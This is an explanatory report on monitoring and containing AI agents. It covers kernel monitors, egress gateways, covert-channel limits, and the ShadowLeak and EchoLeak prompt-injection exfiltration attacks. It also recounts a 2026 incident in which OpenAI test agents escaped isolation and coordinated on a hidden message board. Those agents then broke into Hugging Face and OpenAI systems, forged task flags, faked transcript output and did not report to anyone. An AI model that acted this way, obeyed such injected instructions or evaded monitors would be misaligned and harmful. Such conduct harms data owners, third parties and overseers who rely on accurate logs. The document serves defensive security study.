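All these tools assume that nobody has taken over the kernel. An intruder with root access could switch the monitor off or alter what it records. Running the monitor as root and the agent as an ordinary user reduces this risk, and AgentSight does this when it starts an agent itself. Kashyap and colleagues planted instructions telling agents to find Argus and shut it down, but every attempt failed because Argus ran under a separate account that the agent couldn't access. Separate accounts wouldn't protect the monitor from an agent that had root access.

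The recordings also need protection from deletion and theft. By default, AgentSight saves them in the folder where the user starts it, which will often be the folder the agent is working in. An agent that can delete files there could probably delete the recordings. They may contain prompts, replies and the headers of web requests, so a thief would learn a great deal from them.

The machine's owner could also edit the recordings before handing them to an outside auditor. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no established guarantee in the systems it reviewed that anyone would notice such a change. The auditor would need to install the monitor and send its recordings to storage that the owner can't alter.

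AgentSight's live capture works only on Linux, so most people with a laptop can't use the method yet. On Windows and macOS, it can only read the session files that agents write themselves, so the user still has to rely on the application's own log. Kashyap and colleagues found that macOS has nothing comparable to eBPF and that the Windows version of eBPF lacks the hooks Argus needs.

The agent also has to run on the same machine as the monitor, so if it runs in the provider's cloud, only the provider could install the hooks.

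## Gateways that approve or refuse each outbound connection

AgentSight and AgentLoupe record an agent's connections without blocking them. An egress gateway can record a connection and refuse it. But it can act only on what its rules cover, and a rule that blocks a leak may also block part of the agent's work.

### One request through OpenShell

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes OpenShell's network controls, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* gives a sample policy. The policy lets three programs read from api.github.com, the address software uses to access the code-hosting site GitHub. One of the three is gh, GitHub's command-line program. Suppose an agent under this policy uses gh to post a comment on a bug report.

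1. The program tries to connect. In the Docker version of OpenShell, the sandbox has no network connection, only a private channel to a supervisor process outside it. A program that ignores the proxy settings still can't get around the supervisor.
2. The supervisor identifies the program file that opened the connection and checks that its hash hasn't changed since it first ran. It then looks for a rule that lists this program with this host and port. If there is none, it refuses.
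3. The supervisor looks up the host's address and refuses if the name leads to an internal machine that the policy doesn't declare.
4. The proxy decrypts the connection, using a certificate authority that OpenShell created for this sandbox and added to the trusted lists of common tools.
5. The proxy compares the request's method and path with the rules. A GET request asks for something, while a POST request submits something. The policy allows only reading, and the comment is a POST.
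6. The proxy returns an error that describes the violation, and logs it.

The sample policy explicitly tells the proxy to block such requests. By default, OpenShell logs a request that breaks a method or path rule but still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends starting with this default to learn what the agent normally does, then switching to blocking. If the owner forgets to switch, the gateway will refuse unlisted hosts but let the comment through.

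The policy also lists node, a program that runs JavaScript. The hash check confirms that node hasn't changed but doesn't identify the script it is running, so a script the agent just wrote gets the same access as the owner's tools.

When an agent tries to connect to an unlisted host, OpenShell blocks the connection and, according to NVIDIA, shows a human operator the host, the port and the program. The operator has to decide whether to allow it without seeing the message, because the gateway blocks the connection before the program can send the message. If the operator approves, the host stays permitted until somebody deletes the sandbox.

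An owner can build a simpler gateway from common open-source parts. In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation published a design that uses the web server NGINX as the proxy. Firewall rules drop any outbound traffic that doesn't go through NGINX, which records each request in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for activity data. The author tested the design with an agent called OpenClaw, allowing access only to nginx.org and duckduckgo.com.

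### What Claude Code and Codex restrict

Claude Code includes a sandbox, off by default, with a similar proxy. The list of permitted domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally prompts the user about each new one. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the web-fetching tool and any local tool servers run outside it, so the proxy's log would not include their traffic. To cover everything, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

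By default, this proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the host name the program gives. Anthropic warns that a program could use this to reach a host that isn't on the list. Some ordinary tools, including Docker and most database clients, also don't work in the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, although the user can disable this.

Anthropic's claims for the sandbox have become more modest. The earlier announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary".

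OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has stricter defaults. In the cloud version, setup scripts can use the internet to install what a task needs, but Codex cuts off access before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how to allow specific domains and warns that finding the right ones may take trial and error. OpenAI also offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com.

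On a user's own machine, Codex also starts with network access off. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows that turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user enables a separate proxy feature.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. OpenAI's gateway allows expected destinations, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A second AI agent can give that approval when the risk is low. The security team reads the gateway's decisions alongside the user's prompts and the agent's tool calls, because a refused connection alone doesn't show why the agent tried to make it.

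### Rules on addresses, domains, paths and contents

| A rule on | Can separate | Can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Address | One server from another | Two sites on the same server |
| Domain | One service from another | Two customers' accounts on the same service |
| Method and path | Reading from writing, or one project from another | Two messages sent to the same place |
| Content | Text in a known secret format from other text | A detail the task needs from one it doesn't |

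Rules based on numerical addresses need no decryption, but they go out of date because large services keep changing their addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the Kubernetes cluster system, therefore requires rules based on names. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports the same problem. The company's developers also had to manage temporary exceptions whenever an agent needed a new destination.

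Name lookups may need their own filter, whichever kind of rule an owner chooses. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, points out that lookups through Amazon's standard name server don't pass through its network firewall. Since a lookup contains text, it can carry data out even if the firewall would refuse the connection that normally follows.

Path rules are more precise but take more work. One of NVIDIA's profiles allows model requests with only two combinations of method and path, one for listing the models and one for sending a prompt. This is practical for a service with a small, stable interface.

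A software registry is harder to permit safely. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training a model on programming tasks taken from real projects, while keeping it from downloading the finished fix. The registry for the Go language also served later versions of each task's own project, including copies under other names, so the developers had to write extra refusals for every task.

Restricting an agent to GET requests does more to prevent it from changing things than to prevent leaks. A promotional page, NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), suggests permitting GET and blocking the methods that submit data. But a GET request includes a page's address, which can contain text. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in web pages that led an agent to reveal a secret key in the address of a request.

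Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing content for secrets. The gateway in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) scans each request's body, address and headers for private keys and the access tokens of several online services, and refuses any request that contains one. This works for tokens because they have recognisable formats, but a filter of this kind would let through sensitive text without one, such as a remark about couples counselling.

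### What the rules stopped and what they cost

Researchers have measured little about these gateways. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) classified only one paper under network egress control.

Lan and colleagues compared defences against their planted instructions, running each one 30 times. Without a defence, the agent sent the secret every time. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced this to 67 per cent of runs. Marking the web text as untrusted data made no difference. A domain allowlist stopped every attempt.

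That result was almost guaranteed, because the attacker's site was called evil-collector.net and the allowlist contained only four domains. It still shows that the gateway works even when the model is completely fooled. The agent used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The test provides less evidence about content filters. No secrets got out with a keyword filter or with a filter for random-looking text, but the agent tried to send the secret in only 23 per cent of the runs with the keyword filter and in none of the runs with the other, which therefore had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is active. But by their description, the filters act only after the model has written its request, so it is unclear how they could have changed its behaviour.

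In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested how much restrictions hinder coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions. The second removed administrator rights. The third added a list of 205 permitted domains, made most of the file system read-only and limited the agent's rights further.

Under the strictest rules, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points, for Grok 4.5, and 18.3, for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5's running cost rose by 167 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by only 16 per cent but its success rate fell by 18 points.

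The network rule probably caused only a small part of the lost success. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest rules, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 66.9 per cent when the agents lost administrator rights. Adding all the other restrictions, including the domain list, lowered it only to 65.1 per cent. The domain list alone ruled out one of the seven impossible tasks. Other tasks needed domains that weren't on the list, but the agents could get equivalent software from a permitted domain.

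Finding such substitutes takes time and money. Davidovich and colleagues examined 200 runs of two tasks under the strictest rules and found that the median cost had roughly tripled, almost entirely because agents rebuilt tools from source code or looked for replacement data.

The refusals also fill the log. In about a quarter of the runs with complete records, the gateway refused at least one connection, and these runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. Nobody had hijacked these agents, so an auditor who finds ten refused connections in a log may be looking at an agent that was only trying to install a package. Clearer error messages might reduce the repeated refusals. The gateway in this test refused connections without giving a reason, whereas the one in *Avalon-M1* gives the reason.

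Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether their rules stop leaks, and Lan and colleagues didn't test whether theirs interfere with ordinary work. The two studies used different agents and lists, so combining their results wouldn't show how much a given amount of protection interferes with ordinary work.

### Permitted services that carry data to strangers

An allowlist is most useful for blocking destinations the agent has no reason to contact. Many services that agents need are open to everyone, including whoever wants the data. An agent allowed to send email can write to any address, and one allowed to upload code to GitHub can usually upload it to a public project, which has the same host name as a private one.

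In *Caging the Agents*, for example, the list for operations agents allows connections only to Anthropic's model service and the messaging services Slack and Telegram. This blocks connections to an attacker's own server, but anyone can open a Slack or Telegram account, and the host name doesn't show whose account receives a message.

File storage has the same weakness, although the company that runs the storage service can sometimes correct it. AWS describes a compromised program that copies company files into a stranger's storage account. The company's account and the stranger's are both on Amazon's storage service, so a rule that allows the service's domain allows both. AWS's solution is a rule that refuses any storage that doesn't belong to the organisation, which works because Amazon runs the service and knows who owns each account. A gateway in front of someone else's email service usually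 doesn't have that information.

Unless its model runs locally, an agent needs a connection to the model provider even if the gateway refuses all others. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a system for testing coding agents that might cheat. They noted that a provider's interface may also offer file storage and web search, so one test run could leave files for the next, and the provider's searches would never pass through the gateway. By default, their system therefore forwards only requests for the model to generate text. They have no solution for other permitted domains, and treat misuse of an allowed service as outside their design's scope.

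### How much can leave through permitted connections

Suppose a gateway permits 1,000 web addresses and refuses everything else, and an outsider can see which ones the agent requests. The agent can't write any text of its own. It can still convey information through its choice of address, and the amount has an upper limit:

```
bits conveyed ≤ number of requests × log2(number of choices per request)
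```

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so choosing between two addresses conveys one bit and choosing among four conveys two. Choosing among 1,000 conveys log2(1,000), or 9.97 bits. A typical encryption key has 128 bits, and 128 divided by 9.97 is 12.8, so 13 requests would convey the key.

This is the most an agent could convey, and an ordinary agent conveys far less. But the limit applies however cleverly someone has manipulated the agent, so it is useful to an owner who can't foresee every attack.

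Free text greatly raises the limit. If the dermatology clinic's form has menus for 30 dates, 16 times and 8 kinds of appointment, it allows 3,840 combinations, or 11.9 bits. A notes box that accepts 200 characters, each from a set of 64, adds 6 bits per character, or 1,200 bits in all.

| What the agent can choose | Bits per request | Requests needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One of 8 addresses | 3 | 43 |
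| One of 1,000 addresses | 10 | 13 |
| The form's three menus | 12 | 11 |
| The three menus and the notes box | 1,212 | 1 |

Removing the notes box lowers the limit by 99 per cent. It would also have kept the remark about couples counselling out of the form, without anyone having to judge whether it belonged there. But a patient with something important to tell the clinic would have to phone.

A rate limit spreads requests out without changing how many are needed. With 1,000 permitted addresses and one request an hour, conveying the key would take about half a day. At one request a day, it would take almost two weeks, which gives the owner more time to notice. The timing of requests can also convey information. If the agent can choose the minute in which it makes its hourly request, that adds log2(60), or almost 6 bits, per request. To prevent this, the gateway would have to send requests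 on a fixed schedule.

*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) describes an online advertising system that combines all these restrictions. A model running in a web browser estimates the user's professional group. The system's designers don't trust the model, so its output passes to advertisers through a small program that they can review. This program accepts only a label with four parts, each from a fixed list. It sometimes replaces a part with a random value, and it sends each website at most one label a week. The model can therefore send each site at most about 5.3 bits a week, so sending a 128-bit key to a single site would take about 25 weeks.

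Few agents could work if they were limited to one site an hour. At that rate, even the least active research agent that Jeong and colleagues recorded would need almost three days per question. A rule can also limit an agent's choices without slowing it down. For example, Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

Keeping keys and passwords from the agent protects them better than any of these limits. OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder, and the gateway swaps in the real key only on requests to hosts that are supposed to receive it. Claude Code can do the same if the user lets its proxy decrypt traffic. Placeholders don't work for information the agent needs to read, such as a calendar or a patient's notes. Some of that information is also very small. Whether a patient is pregnant is a single bit, which the agent can reveal by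 choosing which of two permitted addresses to contact.

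## Leaks from agents that run in the provider's cloud

ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on their providers' servers, so the web requests they make themselves never pass through a gateway on the customer's network. In 2025, security researchers reported a way to steal private data through each product. Both attacks began with an email containing instructions for the AI, but only one sent the stolen data through equipment that the customer could monitor.

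### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature, launched in February 2025, that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it reads their email as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a report by a network security company, describes how an outsider could use this connection to steal data from an inbox:

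1. The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email with instructions for AI assistants, which can be invisible to a human reader.
2. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's email.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email along with the others and follows the instructions.
4. The agent finds the details the attacker wants in another email, adds them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opens that address.

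The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. In Radware's demonstration, the agent leaked an employee's full name and home address from a message about personnel matters. Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail, but expects it would also work with other services that Deep Research can read, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub, and could expose contracts or customer records.

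The first attempts failed because the agent recognised the requests as malicious. The researchers worked this out from the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. Visible reasoning can help attackers as well as auditors.

Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a post about the company's defences, reprints the first part of the email and gives a success rate of 50 per cent. Neither company states how many times it ran the test. Radware had several working variants of the email, so the two figures may come from different ones. Even at a 50 per cent success rate, an attacker whose first email failed could send another.

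OpenAI's servers handled everything an investigator would need: the user's request, both emails and the address the agent opened. The customer's gateway carried only encrypted traffic between the user and ChatGPT, as it would for any research task. Monitoring software on the laptop would have missed the theft too, and the user saw no sign of it. Radware could confirm that the data had left because it had staged the attack and could check the server that received the data.

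The customer did have one piece of evidence, the attacker's email. Someone who knew what to look for could search the company's mailboxes for hidden text, but this would show only that an attacker had tried. Radware suggests removing hidden text before an agent reads the email, though it considers this much less effective than continuously checking that the agent's actions fit the user's request. With an agent like Deep Research, probably only OpenAI could run such checks, because the agent acts on OpenAI's servers.

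### EchoLeak: a request from the user's own machine

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a customer's email and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever Copilot had gathered to answer a question. The attacker only had to send an email.

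In EchoLeak, the data left by a different route, through the user's browser. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, explains that the hidden instructions make the assistant put private data into the address of a link in its answer. In his account, the user clicks the link, and the browser's request for that address carries the data to the attacker. Radware, however, groups EchoLeak with attacks that use content such as images, which a browser can load without a click. This fits Aim Labs' description of EchoLeak as a "zero-click" flaw.

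Either way, the request comes from the user's machine, so the customer could have recorded it. A gateway with TLS interception would have captured the full address, including the stolen data, and the Copilot answer that contained the address, so an investigator could have connected the two. Without interception, the gateway would have recorded at most the server's name, which might not have looked suspicious because products of this kind often load images only from a short list of trusted domains. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open.

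### How long the repairs took

| | ShadowLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told the supplier | 18 June 2025 | January 2025 |
| Supplier fixed the flaw | Early August 2025 | May 2025 |
| Time from report to repair | About 7 weeks | About 4 months |
| Who could have recorded the stolen data leaving | OpenAI | The customer |
| Known use against real victims | None reported | None, according to Microsoft |

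OpenAI didn't tell Radware about the August fix, and acknowledged the flaw only on 3 September, when it marked the report as resolved. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw after hearing from Radware. Deep Research launched in February, so the flaw was open for at most about six months.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. One fix to a cloud product protects every customer, but customers can't compare the software before and after the fix, so they have to rely on the supplier or on new tests by outsiders to know whether it worked.

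SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. A customer that had kept decrypted gateway records could have checked part of that claim. For ShadowLeak, neither Radware's report nor OpenAI's later post mentions any victims. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a victim would have seen no sign of the leak. OpenAI was in the best position to search for similar requests, but its post doesn't mention a search.

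### Why Claude's fetch tool refuses a newly written address

In both attacks, the AI had to write a new web address with private data in it. This works because a website receives the whole address that a visitor requests and usually logs it. Claude's fetch tool, which downloads web pages from Anthropic's servers, has a rule against opening addresses of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in one of three places:

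- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the application's developer runs
- the result of an earlier web search or fetch

Suppose the woman booking a skin check asks Claude to read the clinic's page, and an intruder has hidden an instruction there telling Claude to add her weekly commitments to the end of the intruder's web address and open the result. If Claude is fooled and tries, the software checks whether that exact address already appears in the conversation. The intruder's original address may be there, but the version that mentions couples counselling isn't, because Claude has just written it. The tool returns an error and sends nothing to the intruder.

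The check is ordinary software, so it works even if the model follows the hidden instruction. Unlike a content filter, it doesn't have to recognise sensitive text.

When Anthropic released the tool, Willison (2025) tested Claude's consumer app and found that it followed the same rule. He also pointed out that many applications paste outside material, such as an email, into the user's message, and that the tool would then accept an address from that email as if the user had typed it.

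Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a Chinese version of the documentation from November 2026, describes further controls. The tool rejects an address that seems to contain a password or access key, unless the user or developer supplied that key. It also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which limits how much data one request can carry. Developers can exclude any of the three sources, or the results of a particular tool. According to the documentation, this is useful for a tool that runs code, because the code may print an address that Claude wrote, which the fetch tool would then accept by default.

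In July 2026, Willison (2026) reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had found an exception to the rule. Paul got Claude's chat product, which remembers facts from earlier conversations, to disclose a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Anthropic replied that it had already identified the exception internally, so it paid no reward. It has since closed the exception by restricting which addresses the tool will open. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account of the response. Outsiders can't check when Anthropic first knew about it, or how long the exception stayed open after that.

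Willison's report concerns the chat product. According to the November documentation, the API still allows all three sources by default, so developers who want a stricter rule have to set it themselves. The June documentation also warns of a "residual risk" and advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Following that advice would rule out many of the tasks people want an agent for.

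### OpenAI's checks on links

OpenAI's protection depends on whether an address was public before the conversation. *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of public web pages that a crawler compiles without access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent can automatically open any address in the index. If the address isn't there, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

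A URL containing an employee's name and home address would almost certainly fail this check, because the crawler would have had no way to find it. In its post on prompt injection, OpenAI calls the protection Safe Url and lists Deep Research's searches and page visits among the actions it covers. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was its August 2025 fix for ShadowLeak.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but decided it wouldn't be enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to another site, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and OpenAI worries that people would learn to click through them.

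The two companies' rules fail in different ways. Anthropic's rule accepts an address based on where it appeared in the conversation, so it can allow a brand-new page or a private link the user has pasted in. But it also accepts addresses from material that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's rule doesn't rely on anything in the conversation, but it treats any address missing from the index as unverified, even if the page is harmless. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any link to those sites.

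Some links disclose information without an attack. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks where to buy a car nearby and gets a link ending in "London". The link is useful, but clicking it reveals to the car site where the user lives. A warning lets only users who read it decide whether to share that information.

OpenAI limits its guarantee to data in the URL itself. The booking agent typed its remark about couples counselling into a form on a page with an ordinary public URL, so the index check wouldn't catch it. Neither company's rule can stop an agent from revealing a little information by choosing one permitted page over another.

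### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that turns off most of the features an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations, including businesses, universities and health-care providers. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June, but doesn't think most users need it.

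In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the address of a requested page can't carry data to an attacker. Lockdown Mode also disables Deep Research and agent mode, which would have prevented ShadowLeak, and it stops ChatGPT from downloading files and fetching images from the web.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists several limits of the setting. It doesn't stop the model from reading malicious instructions, which could still make an answer wrong. It has no effect on Codex, which has separate network settings. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

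The largest gap is in workspaces managed by an organisation, where administrators decide which connected apps stay available. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result. For example, a comment on a public GitHub project could carry data out even if ChatGPT never opens a web page. Reading from a trusted app is safer, but it gives the agent more private data that could later leak.

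Stored pages also make worse evidence. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not include the time when OpenAI stored the page, and that nobody should rely on them to prove what a page contained at a particular moment. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell from the search results whether a page contained a hidden instruction when the agent read it.

### The records customers receive

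OpenAI and Anthropic both give some customers records of what their agents did. Organisations and developers get the most detailed records, while a person using a chatbot at home may get only what the product displays.

| Record | Who receives it | What it covers | What it omits or may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT compliance records | Administrators of eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Use of supported apps, shared data and connected sources | Activity in unsupported apps; OpenAI doesn't mention a list of web requests |
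| Claude fetch results | The developer of the application | Each address, the time and the page contents | Some fetches made from inside a code run, if the developer chooses |
| Claude Cowork event logs | Administrators in organisations | Events, available afterwards | Live monitoring |

If a company had had access to its ChatGPT records during ShadowLeak, they might have shown Deep Research reading an employee's Gmail, which the employee had asked it to do. The data was stolen through a web request from ChatGPT's own browsing tool, whereas OpenAI describes the records as covering apps and connected sources. Turning on Lockdown Mode doesn't change which records are available.

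Anthropic's fetch results are closer to what an auditor needs. The responses to refused requests may be the most useful, because they include the address Claude tried to open as well as the error. A developer who keeps these responses could search them for attempts to steal data. The tool sometimes returns a stored copy of a page, so a result doesn't always mean the website received a request at that moment. The application's users depend on the developer to keep the record and show it to them.

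The third record in the table comes from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which runs on the customer's own computer and executes code inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this isolation also keeps out the security software that companies install on their laptops. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

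Even a complete list of actions may not reveal a theft. Anthropic writes that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", and that there is no sign to find. This is true if the log records only the call, but one that also kept what the agent had read, as AgentSight's recordings do, would contain the planted instruction.

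## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI tests its models on its own machines, so it controls the host, the network gateway and the model's servers, and it keeps full transcripts. In July 2026, hundreds of agents in one of these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Six days later, OpenAI began investigating because of an alert about its own network, and it took another day to work out that the intruders were its agents.

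### The isolation OpenAI assumed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write working attacks on software with known flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, each agent worked in a separate container with no direct internet connection. It installed software through Artifactory, an internal service that fetches and stores copies of public software packages.

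This was in effect an allowlist with one entry. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet through it, and also used it to exchange messages. Metadata from a container would have shown only connections to the service the agent was supposed to use.

The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory | Nothing reported |
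| 26 May | Agents reached outside websites | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable | Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
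| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory | Nothing reported |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents got internal data from a Hugging Face server | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| 13 July | Agents lost their access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut them off |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool alerted OpenAI |
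| 19 July, 17:37 | Some test runs were still active | OpenAI began stopping them |

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came eleven and a half days after the first outside connection following the rebuild, and almost eight weeks after the earliest ones, in May.

Some of OpenAI's monitoring had worked. The responders to the June alert found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. But according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July and resumed the tests the next day. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

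### How each company found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts through security records for signs of trouble. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

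Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, but not which model had carried out the attack or who was running that model. The attack spread over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned unusual account activity around Artifactory and gave no sign that Hugging Face was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in, and its investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison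 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the attack on its servers a week earlier. The statement also didn't mention the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference.

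The agents left much of their material on public services, where outsiders could find it. The security company HiddenLayer reports that its monitoring found two public repositories the agents used during the incident. The company catalogued 544 objects there, including tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of them.

### The message board

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the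 agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

The main board began with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory service and left a request for help as a folder name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code called a flag. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Many therefore hoped to learn how the scorer worked by finding its code or records of earlier tests at Hugging Face. In fact, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they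 already had.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 per cent. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely, so the motives were probably more mixed than the headline finding suggests.

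Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but none reported it to a human. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered reporting it.

### What METR could read and what it couldn't establish

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI gave them two main sets of records:

- 1.2 million entries from the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board
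- about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long

Wijk and colleagues couldn't read that much in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the records and pick out passages for them to check, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

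To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

Agents had faked output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had arranged for a different command to run. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes and saw no sign that agents had managed to erase earlier entries. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the faked output unless the monitors read different logs. A separate recording made outside the agent's machine could expose such fakes by showing what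 the agent actually sent.

OpenAI limited what the researchers could investigate. The researchers didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Nearly all their evidence dates from 7 to 13 July, so it doesn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. They couldn't run the internal model. They couldn't rule out that the message-board records had been changed, since OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the machines running Artifactory. They also couldn't explain why many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

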